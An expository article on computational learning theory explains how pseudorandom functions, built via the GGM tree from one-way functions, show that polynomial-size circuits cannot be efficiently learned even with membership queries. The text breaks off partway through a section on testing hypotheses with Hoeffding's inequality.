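# Why pseudorandom functions make learning from queries hard

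## Learning a hidden function by asking for its values

Computational learning theory studies which functions a program can learn from data in a reasonable amount of time. Its standard model goes back to Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Researchers have since found learning algorithms for many kinds of functions and proved, under assumptions, that no fast algorithm exists for others. One of the shortest proofs that no fast algorithm exists uses pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but which no efficient program without the key can tell from random functions. The result applies even to a learner that can query the hidden function's value at any input.

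The proof needs a few definitions and a distinction between two limits on a learner, data and time.

### Functions, circuits and concept classes

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns a single bit. There are 2^n possible inputs, and so 2^(2^n) different functions, a number with 309 digits when n = 10. A Boolean circuit represents such a function using AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate takes its inputs from the n input bits or from earlier gates, and the last gate outputs the answer. The size of the circuit is its number of gates. A family of circuits has polynomial size if the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3. Any program that runs in polynomial time on n-bit inputs can be converted into a circuit of polynomial size, so the theory uses these circuits to model everything that a computer can feasibly compute.

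A learner that knew nothing about the hidden function in advance could not infer its values at inputs it hadn't queried, because an arbitrary function's values at some inputs don't constrain its values at others. The theory therefore gives the learner a concept class, a known set of functions that includes the hidden one. One example is the class of conjunctions, such as "x1 AND NOT x4". With n variables, there are 3^n conjunctions, since each variable appears plain, appears negated or does not appear.

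A learner can get information about the target f in two ways. A random example is a pair (x, f(x)), with x drawn from a probability distribution D that the learner does not control. A membership query is a request for f(x) at an input x that the learner chooses, possibly based on earlier answers. The name comes from treating f as the set of inputs on which it equals 1, so f(x) shows whether x is a member. Valiant's paper had both, as routines called EXAMPLES and ORACLE, although EXAMPLES returned only inputs on which the target is 1. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, compares a membership query to an experiment that a scientist designs and carries out.

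### Probably approximately correct

Requiring the learner to find the target exactly is too strict. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers the functions that equal 1 at just one of the 2^n strings and 0 at all the others. A learner may need 2^n − 1 membership queries to find that one string. Yet if all inputs are equally likely, a learner that always answers 0 errs on only one input in 2^n. Angluin shows that under any other distribution, a good approximation takes a number of random examples that grows only linearly with n. The sample will very probably contain the string where the function equals 1 unless that string is rare, in which case missing it adds little error.

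PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", builds this tolerance into the definition. The learner outputs a hypothesis h, its best guess at f. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) when x comes from D, the same distribution that supplies the random examples. A PAC learner for a class receives two numbers ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every target in the class it must output, with probability at least 1−δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. The ε allows for rare inputs that the learner never saw, and the δ allows for an unlucky sample. The learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target's description. (Valiant's first version had one parameter doing both jobs. Angluin's already has the two.)

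In the original, distribution-free form of the model, the learner must succeed for every distribution D. A common variant fixes D to be uniform, so that all 2^n inputs are equally likely. This makes the learner's task easier, since a method that works for every distribution also works for the uniform one, and it makes a proof of hardness stronger. Membership queries also make the task easier and a hardness proof stronger, but D still determines how much each mistake in the hypothesis counts.

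Whether a concept class is easy to learn can depend on what form the hypothesis may take. Consider formulas that are an OR of three conjunctions. Servedio presents the proof that if the learner must answer with a formula of this form, an efficient learner would yield a fast randomised algorithm for deciding whether three colours suffice to colour the nodes of a graph so that no two neighbours match. Nobody expects such an algorithm to exist. But the distributive law lets us rewrite every such formula as an AND of clauses with at most three variables each, and Valiant had already shown how to learn formulas of that second kind efficiently. So the class is easy to learn if the learner may answer in the second form. Learning is called improper when the hypothesis may be any efficiently computable function, inside or outside the concept class. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations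 on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, separate hardness results that hold only for a restricted form of hypothesis from "representation-independent" ones, which hold for any hypothesis with a polynomial-size circuit. Hardness results based on pseudorandom functions are representation-independent.

One can also ask for much less accuracy. Under the uniform distribution, a hypothesis that tosses a coin at every input has error 1/2 on average, and a weak learner need only beat this by 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. In the distribution-free model, weak learning is equivalent to accurate learning, because boosting turns a weak learner that works under every distribution into an accurate one. The equivalence fails under the uniform distribution alone. An example is the class of monotone functions, in which changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. As Servedio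 recounts, Kearns, Li and Valiant found a polynomial-time learner for all monotone functions that beats error 1/2 by a margin of order 1/n. O'Donnell and Wimmer later improved the margin to order (log n)/√n, and a lower bound of Blum and colleagues shows that no polynomial-time learner can achieve a margin of larger order. Monotone functions are therefore weakly learnable under the uniform distribution but not learnable to high accuracy, so a theorem that rules out weak learning in this setting is stronger than one that rules out only high accuracy.

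### A hidden parity

Some very large classes can be learned with a few well-chosen queries. For example, a parity function has a hidden set S of positions, and its value is 1 if an odd number of the input bits in those positions are 1. There are 2^n parfunctions of this kind on n bits, one for each S. To find S, the learner queries the n unit vectors, which are the strings with a single 1. When that 1 is in position i, the answer is 1 exactly when i belongs to S.

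Take n = 4 and suppose that the hidden set is {1, 3, 4}. The learner sees the following.

| Query | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | position 1 is in S |
| 0100 | 0 | position 2 is not in S |
| 0010 | 1 | position 3 is in S |
| 0001 | 1 | position 4 is in S |

The target is therefore x1 + x3 + x4 modulo 2, and the learner can now predict the other twelve values without asking. At 1101, for instance, the value is 1 + 0 + 1 = 0 modulo 2. No method can always identify the target with fewer than four queries, since three yes-or-no answers distinguish at most eight possibilities and there are sixteen parities.

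Random examples work nearly as well here. Each one gives a linear equation in n unknown bits, which indicate whether each position belongs to S, and Gaussian elimination solves the system. Under the uniform distribution, n + 10 examples determine S with probability above 99.9%. For n = 128, that means 138 examples and a small computation.

### Enough data, too many candidates

The parity learner succeeds because it exploits algebra. A learner that knows nothing useful about a class except the list of its members can still learn from surprisingly few examples. Suppose the class contains 2^k functions, as it does when a k-bit key selects the function. The learner draws m random examples, tries every function in the class, and outputs the first that agrees with all of them. The search always finds a function because the target itself agrees with every example.

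It remains to see how large m must be. Call a function bad if its error exceeds ε. A given bad function agrees with a single random example with probability below 1−ε, and so with all m independent examples with probability below (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than 2^k bad functions, so the chance that any of them survives is below 2^k · e^(−εm). This is at most δ as soon as

m ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

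Servedio credits the general bound, which has the logarithm of the number of hypotheses in place of k ln 2, to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1987). For k = 128 and ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is (88.7 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 9,300 examples, which would fit in a small file. But there are 2^128 candidates, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years. Each additional bit of key adds about 69 examples and doubles the number of candidates.

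The size of the class cannot fully explain the difficulty, because there are also exactly 2^128 parities on 128 bits, and those are easy to learn. A class is hard to learn when there is no shortcut through the list of candidates. Bogdanov and Rosen write in *Pseudorandom Functions* that a number of random examples proportional to the key length contains enough information to learn a pseudorandom function, but no efficient algorithm can extract it.

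Learning even the class of all circuits of a given size requires only a moderate number of examples. In a circuit with s gates on n inputs, each gate has one of three types and takes at most two inputs from at most s + n wires, so there are at most (3(s+n)^2)^s such circuits. With n = 100, s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the bound gives about 1.5 million examples, out of 2^100 possible inputs. For polynomial-size circuits, the number of examples is polynomial.

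This is also why the definition of improper learning requires a hypothesis that is efficient to evaluate. Without that condition, a learner could collect its 9,300 examples and immediately output the instruction "search the class for the first function that agrees with these examples, and apply it to x". This hypothesis is accurate and quick to write down, but evaluating it at one input takes 2^128 steps. To rule this out, Servedio counts a learner as running in time t only if its hypotheses also run in time t.

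### Why hardness for circuits needs an assumption

If data is not the obstacle, then a proof that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn has to be about computation, which connects it to the best-known open problem in the subject, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Finding a circuit with at most s gates that agrees with a list of examples is an NP problem, since one can check a proposed circuit by running it on the list.

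Suppose that P = NP. A polynomial-time algorithm could then decide whether an agreeing circuit exists, and whether one exists whose description begins with a given string of bits. It could therefore construct such a circuit by fixing the description one bit at a time. By the counting bound, a circuit of size at most s that agrees with enough random examples has error at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. (A learner that does not know s can try 1, 2, 3 and so on.) Polynomial-size circuits would then be efficiently learnable under every distribution, without membership queries. Valiant asked in 1984 whether P = NP would make all interesting classes learnable, and this argument shows that it would for classes of small circuits. An unconditional proof that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. So would an unconditional proof that pseudorandom functions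 exist, as Bogdanov and Rosen observe, because finding a key that agrees with known values is also an NP problem.

P ≠ NP was still unproved in December 2026, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on his blog, Computational Complexity. Two related results that autumn did not settle the question. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart for circuits that add and multiply, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it does not carry over to circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates. In October OpenAI had disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem on formulas with n variables, requires time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time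 of about 2^(n log log n/√log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. This is still far above any polynomial, so it does not refute P ≠ NP, but it does show that a hardness assumption behind a great many results was false.

P ≠ NP is not known to be enough either. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao ask whether P ≠ NP implies that no efficient learner exists for polynomial-size circuits, an assumption they call "Learning is Hard". They show that several standard kinds of proof could establish this implication only by also proving something that complexity theorists consider implausible or that would be a major breakthrough in cryptography. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between P ≠ NP, which means that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, perhaps very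 unusual ones, and learning, where the inputs are drawn at random. Proofs that improper learning is hard therefore assume that certain problems are hard on average, and cryptography is the natural source of such problems.

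## Valiant's 1984 remark and the first pseudorandom functions

Alan Turing in effect made a claim about learnability decades before anyone defined it. Turing (1950) was answering the argument that humans cannot be machines because nobody can find laws that fix what a person will do. He replied that a failed search proves little, since an observer may be unable to work out the laws of even a very small machine. His example was a program he had written for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He wrote that he "would defy anyone to learn from these replies" enough to predict the reply to an untried number, and he considered a thousand years a reasonable time to try.

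At two seconds a reply, a thousand years yields about 16 billion replies, or roughly one for every 600,000 possible inputs. This alone doesn't show that the program is hard to learn, since the parity learner finds its target from an even smaller fraction of the inputs by looking for a particular structure. Turing gave no argument that his program lacked such structure.

### An unbreakable cipher is an unlearnable function

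Valiant made a similar claim about encryption. In a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher, the attacker obtains the encryptions of messages it chooses, and may pick each message after seeing the earlier results. Valiant supposed that some cipher withstands this attack so well that, even after polynomially many encryptions, no feasible computation yields a program that computes or approximates the encryption function. The encryptions are answers to membership queries and the program is a hypothesis, so assuming that the cipher withstands the attack amounts to assuming that its encryption functions are not learnable. Anyone who holds the key can encrypt quickly, so these functions have polynomial-size circuits, and the class of all such circuits is not learnable either.

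Valiant called this "circumstantial evidence from cryptography". The implication is sound, but its premise already amounts to unlearnability. He could not derive any cipher's immunity from a simpler assumption, and cryptographers had only begun to develop the tools for doing so. DES, a widely used cipher, dated from the mid-1970s, but Bogdanov and Rosen point out that there was no methodology at that time for stating precisely what security it should have.

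Later in the same paper Valiant wrote that it would be interesting to have negative results beyond this "informal cryptographic evidence", and he reported that one had just appeared. It showed that if factoring integers is intractable, unrestricted Boolean circuits are not learnable from random examples and queries. He cited another paper for the proof. He noted that the result covered only queries that specify every bit, whereas his ORACLE also accepted inputs with some bits left blank, and returned 1 only if the target equals 1 however one fills in the blanks.

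### What it means for a function to look random

Valiant cited the conference version of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's *How to Construct Random Functions*, which has Turing's challenge as its epigraph. Their "poly-random collections" are now called pseudorandom function families, or PRFs.

Write n for the length of the key and k for the length of the input. A family has one function F_s for each n-bit key s, and F_s takes a k-bit input x to an ℓ-bit output F_s(x). The definition compares two experiments. In the first, someone draws the key s uniformly at random and keeps it secret. In the second, someone draws R uniformly from all functions with k-bit inputs and ℓ-bit outputs. In both, a program D called the distinguisher has oracle access to the function: it can make membership queries, including adaptive ones that depend on earlier answers, but cannot look at how the values arise.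 At the end D guesses either "pseudorandom" or "random". Its advantage is

|Pr[D guesses "pseudorandom" with oracle F_s] − Pr[D guesses "pseudorandom" with oracle R]|,

where the probabilities cover the choice of s or R and any coins that D tosses. The family is pseudorandom if it meets two conditions:

- a polynomial-time program computes F_s(x) from s and x;
- every polynomial-time distinguisher has negligible advantage, meaning that its advantage eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p.

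To state concrete bounds, Bogdanov and Rosen call a family (t, ε)-pseudorandom if every distinguisher with a circuit of size at most t has advantage at most ε.

The parities meet the first condition but fail the second. D can query the inputs 1000, 0100 and 1100 (padded with zeros if n is larger than 4) and guess "pseudorandom" if the third answer is the sum of the first two modulo 2. Every parity passes this check, and a random function passes with probability 1/2, so three queries give an advantage of 1/2. Ten such checks on separate triples of inputs raise the advantage to 1 − 1/1024.

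Given unlimited time, the exhaustive search that learns any class with short keys also distinguishes any PRF F_s from a random function R. With 128-bit keys and one-bit outputs, 138 queries are enough, because some key always matches every answer from F_s, but the chance that any key matches every answer from R is at most 1/1024. A PRF therefore looks random only to observers who don't have enough time for this search.

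Turing's program was one fixed function, and no fixed function can be pseudorandom. The definition covers all distinguishers, including one whose code contains the function's correct values at ten inputs. That distinguisher queries the ten inputs and compares the answers with its stored values. Its advantage is at least 1 − 1/1024, even if the function outputs only one bit. Drawing a key at random after fixing the distinguisher prevents this, because no small program can store values for all 2^n keys. Turing's challenge made sense because the people he challenged had not seen the program, and the secret key builds that condition into the definition.

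Either condition is easy to satisfy alone, but it is hard to have short keys, fast evaluation and apparent randomness at once. A random function meets the second condition, but with k = ℓ = 128 it takes 2^135 bits to write down. Goldreich and colleagues consider a compromise, which is to choose 2^n functions at random and number them. Each function then has an n-bit index, but with probability 1 no polynomial-time program computes the functions' values from their indices.

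The definition also covers the queries that Valiant set aside, at least for functions with one-bit outputs. Such a query asks whether the function equals 1 on every completion of a partly blank input. If there are at most n completions, a distinguisher can query them all. Otherwise it queries n different completions at random and answers "no" if any value is 0. For a random function, all n values equal 1 with probability only 2^(−n). If this happened noticeably more often for a PRF, the same test would distinguish the PRF from a random function. So the answer is "no" with overwhelming probability in both experiments, and leaving blanks gives an efficient program no real help.

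### Growing a function from a generator

By 1984 cryptographers knew how to make strings that look random. A pseudorandom generator (PRG) is an efficient map G from a random n-bit seed to a longer string that no efficient program can tell from a uniformly random string of the same length. Blum and Micali introduced the idea in 1982 with a construction that relied on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, and Yao gave the definition now in use.

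A generator by itself does not yield a hard concept class. One could answer each new query with the next bit of the generator's output and keep a list so that repeated queries get the same answer. To an efficient observer, this looks like a random function. But the answer at x depends on when it is asked for, and the list grows with every new query, so no small circuit computes the values. A PRF must compute any of exponentially many values directly from the key alone, in any order. Blum, Blum and Shub's generator allows fast access to any of its first 2^n bits, but they proved only that a single polynomially long run of consecutive bits looks random. Goldreich and colleagues note that someone who saw two runs far apart might easily compute other bits.

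Their own construction, known as GGM after their initials, gets direct access by arranging calls to G in a tree. It needs a generator that doubles the length of its seed. Split the 2n-bit output into halves, G(s) = G0(s)G1(s), each as long as the seed. Then each half can serve as a new seed. Picture a binary tree of depth k with the key s at the root. A node with label r gives its left child the label G0(r) and its right child the label G1(r). The input x is a set of directions from the root, where 0 means left and 1 means right, and the value F_s(x) is the label of the leaf at the end of the path:

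F_s(x1x2…xk) = G_xk(… G_x2(G_x1(s)) …).

A toy generator with two-bit seeds is enough to follow the steps, though it offers no security.

| Seed r | G0(r) | G1(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 01 |
| 01 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 00 | 11 |
| 11 | 01 | 00 |

Suppose the key is 10 and the input is 011. The first input bit is 0, so the first step goes left to the label G0(10) = 00. The second bit is 1, which leads to G1(00) = 01. The third is also 1 and leads to the leaf G1(01) = 10, so F_10(011) = 10. The same procedure gives 00, 11, 11, 10, 11, 10, 10, 01 at the eight inputs from 000 to 111. Learning theory usually deals with Boolean functions, and keeping only the first bit of each value gives one, here 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Dropping the second bit cannot help a distinguisher, since it could already ignore that bit.

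The toy function has a visible flaw in that its values at 010 and 011 are the same as its values at 100 and 101. This happens because two nodes on the second level both have the label 01, and nodes with equal labels have identical subtrees. With only four possible labels, such collisions are unavoidable. With 128-bit labels, a distinguisher that made a million queries on 128-bit inputs would involve about 2^27 nodes, and if their labels were random, the probability of a collision would be only about 2^(−75).

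For a 128-bit input the tree has 2^128 leaves, but nobody ever builds it. One evaluation follows one path and calls G 128 times.

### Why the tree looks random

The security proof turns any distinguisher for the function into a distinguisher for the generator. It uses a hybrid argument, a sequence of imaginary experiments that replaces the pseudorandom function with a random one in small steps. The generator's security makes each experiment hard to distinguish from the next.

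In experiment i, every node on level i of the tree gets an independent, uniformly random label. G generates the labels below level i, and the levels above it are not used. In experiment 0 only the root label is chosen at random, so the leaves give the values of the pseudorandom function. In experiment k all the leaves have independent random labels, so their values are those of a random function. Let p_i be the probability that D guesses "pseudorandom" in experiment i. If D has advantage δ, then p_0 and p_k differ by δ. Since p_0 − p_k is the sum of the k differences p_i − p_{i+1}, at least one of these has absolute value δ/k or more.

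The experiments in such a pair, i and i+1, differ only in the labels on level i+1. In experiment i, two siblings on that level have labels G0(r) and G1(r), where r is their parent's random label, while in experiment i+1 their labels are independent random strings. To distinguish the experiments, D must therefore tell G(r) from 2n random bits, for many values of r at once.

Level i has 2^i nodes, and a proof that replaced the labels below them one node at a time would take up to 2^i steps, which would make the bound useless. But D makes only some polynomial number q of queries, so it sees the effects of at most q nodes on any level. The proof fills in labels only when a query needs them. Suppose that someone hands over q strings of 2n bits each, which are either all outputs of G on independent random seeds or all uniformly random. A test for these strings runs D and answers each query x as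 follows:

1. Look at the first i bits of x, which determine a node on level i.
2. If no earlier query went through this node, take the next unused string and give its two halves to the node's two children as labels.
3. Follow bit i+1 of x to one of these children, apply G along the rest of the path, and return the label of the leaf.

The test ends by outputting D's guess. D was in experiment i if the strings came from G and in experiment i+1 if they were random. The labels that the test never filled in make no difference, because D never saw anything that depended on them. So the test distinguishes G's outputs from random strings with advantage at least δ/k.

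One more hybrid argument reduces q strings to one. Consider mixed lists, in which the first j strings come from G and the others are random. As j runs from 0 to q, the list changes from all random to all pseudorandom, and some single step must account for an advantage of at least δ/(kq). To test one unknown string, put it in that position and generate the others. If every test of the allowed size has advantage at most ε against the generator, it follows that

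δ ≤ k·q·ε.

For inputs of 128 bits and 2^20 queries (about a million), the factor kq is 2^27, so if the generator has ε = 2^(−80), the advantage is at most 2^(−53). Asymptotically, k and q are polynomials, and a polynomial multiple of a negligible quantity is still negligible.

The test also takes longer to run than D, since it has to run D, evaluate G up to kq times and recognise repeated prefixes. In the circuit model of Bogdanov and Rosen, the simplest way to recognise them takes on the order of kq² gates. Their theorem therefore shows that the function is secure only against distinguishers of size well below √(t/k), where t is the size of distinguisher that the generator is secure against. They observe that a random-access machine can recognise repeated prefixes in fewer steps, so less security is lost.

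### From one-way functions to generators

The construction assumes a generator, and natural candidates are hard to find because the definition requires every efficient test to fail. The requirement for one-way functions is weaker. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but no efficient program, given f(x) for a random x, finds any x′ with f(x′) = f(x), except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate, since inverting it means factoring the product. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999), in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, list others based on discrete logarithms, coding theory and the subset sum problem. A one-way function may still reveal much of its input. For example, it could output half of the input unchanged and be hard to invert only on the other half.

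The simplest way to build a generator is from a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. The generator takes random n-bit strings x and r and outputs f(x), r, and the parity of the bits of x in the positions where r has a 1. Since f is a permutation, f(x) and r together are 2n uniformly random bits. Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that no efficient program can predict the last bit from the others noticeably better than by guessing, so the generator turns 2n random bits into 2n + 1 bits that look random. To stretch the output further, one sets the extra bit aside, feeds the other 2n bits back in as the next seed, and repeats until there are enough bits.

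If f is not a permutation, this fails at the first step. Many inputs may share an output, and f(x) may be far from uniform, for example by always starting with a row of zeros. Yao's 1982 construction worked for one-way permutations. In *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*, Levin showed that a function that stays hard to invert after several repeated applications is enough to build a generator, and that generators exist only if such functions do. Goldreich and colleagues mean this condition when they refer to one-way functions in their 1986 paper.

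Håstad and colleagues removed the extra condition. They work with entropy, which measures the information in a random string in bits. Applying a function can never increase entropy, so a generator's output never has more entropy than its n-bit seed, but it can be indistinguishable from a string that does. They start with any one-way function and use it to build a map whose output appears to have more entropy than it really has. They then use that map to build a second one, whose output appears to have more entropy than its seed. Finally, they run many independent copies of the second map in parallel and use hash functions to compress the outputs into a string that looks uniformly random.

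The original construction needs a long seed, on the order of n^8 random bits for a one-way function on n bits, according to Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*. Ignoring constant factors, that is 2^56 bits for n = 128, or about nine million gigabytes. Later constructions reduced the exponent to about 3. The security proof remained intricate through several improvements, and Mazor and Pass set out to simplify it in *Counting Unpredictable Bits* (2023). The seed length doesn't matter for the existence of PRFs, because any polynomial length is enough.

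The converse implications have short proofs. Listing a PRF's values at fixed inputs, F_s(1), F_s(2) and so on, gives a generator once the list is longer than the key. A length-doubling generator G is in turn a one-way function. If some program could invert G, one could recognise G's outputs by trying to invert a given string and checking the result. The attempt would often succeed on an output of G and almost always fail on a random string, since at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) strings are outputs. One-way functions, pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions therefore either all exist or none do.

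### A pseudorandom function inside the small circuits

For a fixed key s, a circuit can compute F_s(x) by chaining k copies of a circuit for G. After each copy, a selector uses the next bit of x to choose which half of the output to keep. The selector needs three gates for each of the n bits it passes on and one more to negate the input bit, so if G has a circuit with c gates, the whole circuit has at most k(c + 3n + 1) gates. This bound is polynomial, so if one-way functions exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits contains a PRF. A learner for the class must succeed on F_s for every key s, and such a learner could be used to distinguish F_s from a random function.

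Goldreich and colleagues draw this conclusion from a comparison between prediction and physics, where one hopes that the laws are simple, can run chosen experiments, and wants only an approximate answer. If one-way functions exist, they write, it is false to conjecture that every function that is easy to evaluate with a hidden key can be approximately inferred after temporary access to its values. Their conclusion is the same as Valiant's, but their premise is much weaker. Valiant had to assume a cipher that resists every learner, whereas after GGM and the work on generators it is enough to assume that some efficiently computable function is hard to invert. Such a function exists if factoring is hard.

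### How many calls to the generator are necessary

The GGM circuit is deep because each call to G needs the result of the call before it, so a k-bit input takes k calls in sequence. Levin shortened this chain by adding a random hash function h to the key and running the tree on h(x) instead of x. The function h maps any two different inputs to the same m-bit string with probability 2^(−m). The result can differ noticeably from a random function only if two queries collide under h, which happens with probability at most q²/2^(m+1) for q queries. The length m only needs to grow slightly faster than log n, because 2^m then exceeds every polynomial in n. With n = 128 and m = (log2 n)² = 49, a thousand queries produce a collision with probability about one in a billion, and the tree has 49 levels regardless of the input's length.

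Nobody has found a general construction with fewer calls, and researchers have studied in several papers whether one can exist. They consider black-box constructions, such as GGM, which use the generator only by running it and whose security proofs use a distinguisher only by running it. Miles and Viola showed in 2011 that a black-box construction cannot consist of calling the generator once and outputting one bit of the result. Beimel, Malkin and Mazor (2024) extended this work in *Structural Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* and proved that GGM is optimal among constructions with a similar tree structure.

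Alon, Dinur and Venkitasubramaniam (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions*, drop the tree structure but require the calls to be non-adaptive, meaning that no seed can depend on the generator's outputs. They prove that no such construction can make asymptotically fewer than n/log n calls when the inputs are at least as long as the generator's seed. For shorter inputs, of length k, the threshold is k/log k. This holds even if the function has one-bit outputs and the distinguisher gets its values only at random inputs. The theorem's one technical condition is that the number of times the security proof runs the distinguisher must not grow with the number of queries the distinguisher makes. As far as they know, every security proof in the literature meets this condition.

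The usual proof of such a result describes an imaginary world that has a secure generator but in which an efficient attack breaks the proposed function. Alon and colleagues explain why this approach may fail here even if the function calls the generator G only once. One such function hashes the input, applies G to the result, and outputs the parity of a secret random subset of the resulting bits. If G is truly random, the function's values at polynomially many inputs are statistically close to random bits, so there may be no efficient attack. The researchers instead use an attacker with unlimited computing time that searches through all the keys. A black-box security proof must also work with this attacker. They show that one can imitate the attacker using only the calls to G that the proof already makes. Together, the proof and the imitation would break a random G with far fewer calls than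 breaking it requires, which is a contradiction.

GGM with Levin's shortcut makes only slightly more than log n calls, far fewer than n/log n. This does not contradict the lower bound, because GGM's calls are adaptive. It needs so few calls because it feeds the generator's outputs back in as seeds. A second theorem of Alon and colleagues covers adaptive calls, for functions with long outputs. If each call to the generator adds only one bit to its seed, a function with n-bit outputs needs almost n/log n calls, and GGM uses slightly more than n, so there is little room for improvement. Whether a few adaptive calls could be enough for generators that double the length of their seed remains open. None of these bounds applies to constructions that exploit the algebra of a particular hard problem, and some of those have much shallower circuits.

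## How a learner becomes a test for randomness

If a concept class contains a pseudorandom function (PRF), an efficient learner for the class can see some of the PRF's values and predict others noticeably better than chance. No program can do this for a random function, because its unseen values are like fair coin tosses. Running the learner and checking its predictions against the function would therefore distinguish the PRF from a random function. By the definition of a PRF, no efficient program can do that, so no such learner exists.

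To keep the formulas short, let keys and inputs each have n bits and each function return one bit. C is a concept class that contains F_s for every key s, and L is a polynomial-time PAC learner for C under the uniform distribution. L may use any mix of random examples and membership queries.

### The distinguisher

The distinguisher D has oracle access to a function g, which is either F_s with a random secret key or a random function R. It runs L with g as the target:

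1. Start L with fixed values of ε and δ.
2. When L makes a membership query, send the same query to g and return the answer.
3. When L asks for a random example, draw x uniformly, query g at x, and return (x, g(x)).
4. When L outputs a hypothesis h, draw a fresh uniform input x, query g at x, and compute h(x). Guess "pseudorandom" if h(x) = g(x), and "random" otherwise.

If g is F_s, this is an ordinary run of L on a target in C. If g is R, the target is almost certainly outside C, so L's guarantees no longer apply, and L may never stop. L's running time on targets in C has a polynomial bound, so D stops the run and guesses "random" if L exceeds it. D limits the time for evaluating h in the same way. These limits are never exceeded when g is F_s, and when g is R, a timeout can only reduce the chance that D guesses "pseudorandom". Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific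 Learning* (1993) instead uses a coin toss to decide the guess after a timeout, which works equally well.

Suppose that g = F_s. Whatever the key, L outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1−δ, and such a hypothesis matches F_s at a fresh uniform input with probability at least 1−ε. So

Pr[D guesses "pseudorandom" with oracle F_s] ≥ (1−δ)(1−ε).

Now suppose that g = R. Drawing all 2^n values of R in advance has the same effect as tossing a coin for each value when a query first asks for it, so imagine that the coins fall one at a time. Let q be the number of inputs whose values L saw, through queries and examples together. The fresh input x is independent of L's run, so it is one of these q inputs with probability at most q/2^n, and in that event we can generously assume that h is right. Otherwise the coin for R(x) is still in the air when L outputs h, and it lands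 on h(x) with probability exactly 1/2. Therefore

Pr[D guesses "pseudorandom" with oracle R] ≤ q/2^n + (1 − q/2^n)/2 = 1/2 + q/2^(n+1).

The advantage of D is at least the difference,

(1−δ)(1−ε) − 1/2 − q/2^(n+1).

If ε = δ = 0.1, n = 128, and L receives 2^40 values (about a trillion), then D outputs "pseudorandom" with probability at least 0.81 on the PRF and at most 0.5 + 2^(−89) on a random function. Its advantage is therefore at least 0.31 − 10^(−26), but an efficient distinguisher can have only a negligible advantage against a PRF. So if C contains a PRF, no polynomial-time algorithm learns C under the uniform distribution, even with membership queries. It follows that none learns C in the distribution-free model.

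Since PRFs can be constructed from one-way functions, this shows that no efficient program learns polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions exist. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, therefore treat learning unrestricted polynomial-size circuits as intractable under cryptographic conjectures.

The reduction also loses little. As Bogdanov and Rosen state it, a learner of circuit size t gives a distinguisher that is larger only by a constant multiple of the input length, and whose advantage is nearly the learner's full margin over chance. The security proof for the GGM tree loses much more, and in the earlier example with 128-bit inputs and 2^20 queries it left a possible advantage of 2^(−53). A learner for this function that saw fewer than 2^20 values and stayed within the size limit could therefore predict the value at a fresh input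 with probability at most 1/2 + 2^(−53) + 2^(−109). The last term comes from turning the learner into a test and is negligible next to 2^(−53).

The chance of hitting an input that L has already seen can be larger. Kharitonov's functions take their values from a pseudorandom string of only N bits, and inputs with the same last log2 N bits share a value. If the string is truly random, the calculation above gives L a probability of 1/2 + q/(2N) of predicting correctly. For a learner that takes at most n^a steps and predicts correctly with probability 1/2 + 1/n^c on the pseudorandom string, Kharitonov sets N = n^(a+c), so that repeats add at most 1/(2n^c) to the 1/2 chance of guessing a random bit. If n = 128, a = 2 and c = 1, the string has about two million bits and the learner sees at most 16,384 of them. It then predicts correctly with probability at least 1/2 + 1/128 if the string is pseudorandom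 and at most 1/2 + 1/256 if it is truly random.

### Marking the hypothesis at many inputs

Testing on one fresh input is enough for a good learner, but may not be for a weaker one. With ε = δ = 0.3, the learner is right on 70% of inputs in 70% of its runs, which no program can achieve on a random function. But the lower bound on its chance of predicting the fresh input correctly, (1−δ)(1−ε), is only 0.49. Guessing achieves 1/2 on a random function, so the bound doesn't prove that the test can tell the two cases apart.

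D can do better by drawing m fresh inputs and counting how often h is right. By Hoeffding's inequality, if m independent events each have probability a, the fraction of them that occur exceeds a + t with probability at most e^(−2mt²), and the same bound holds for the probability that it falls below a − t.

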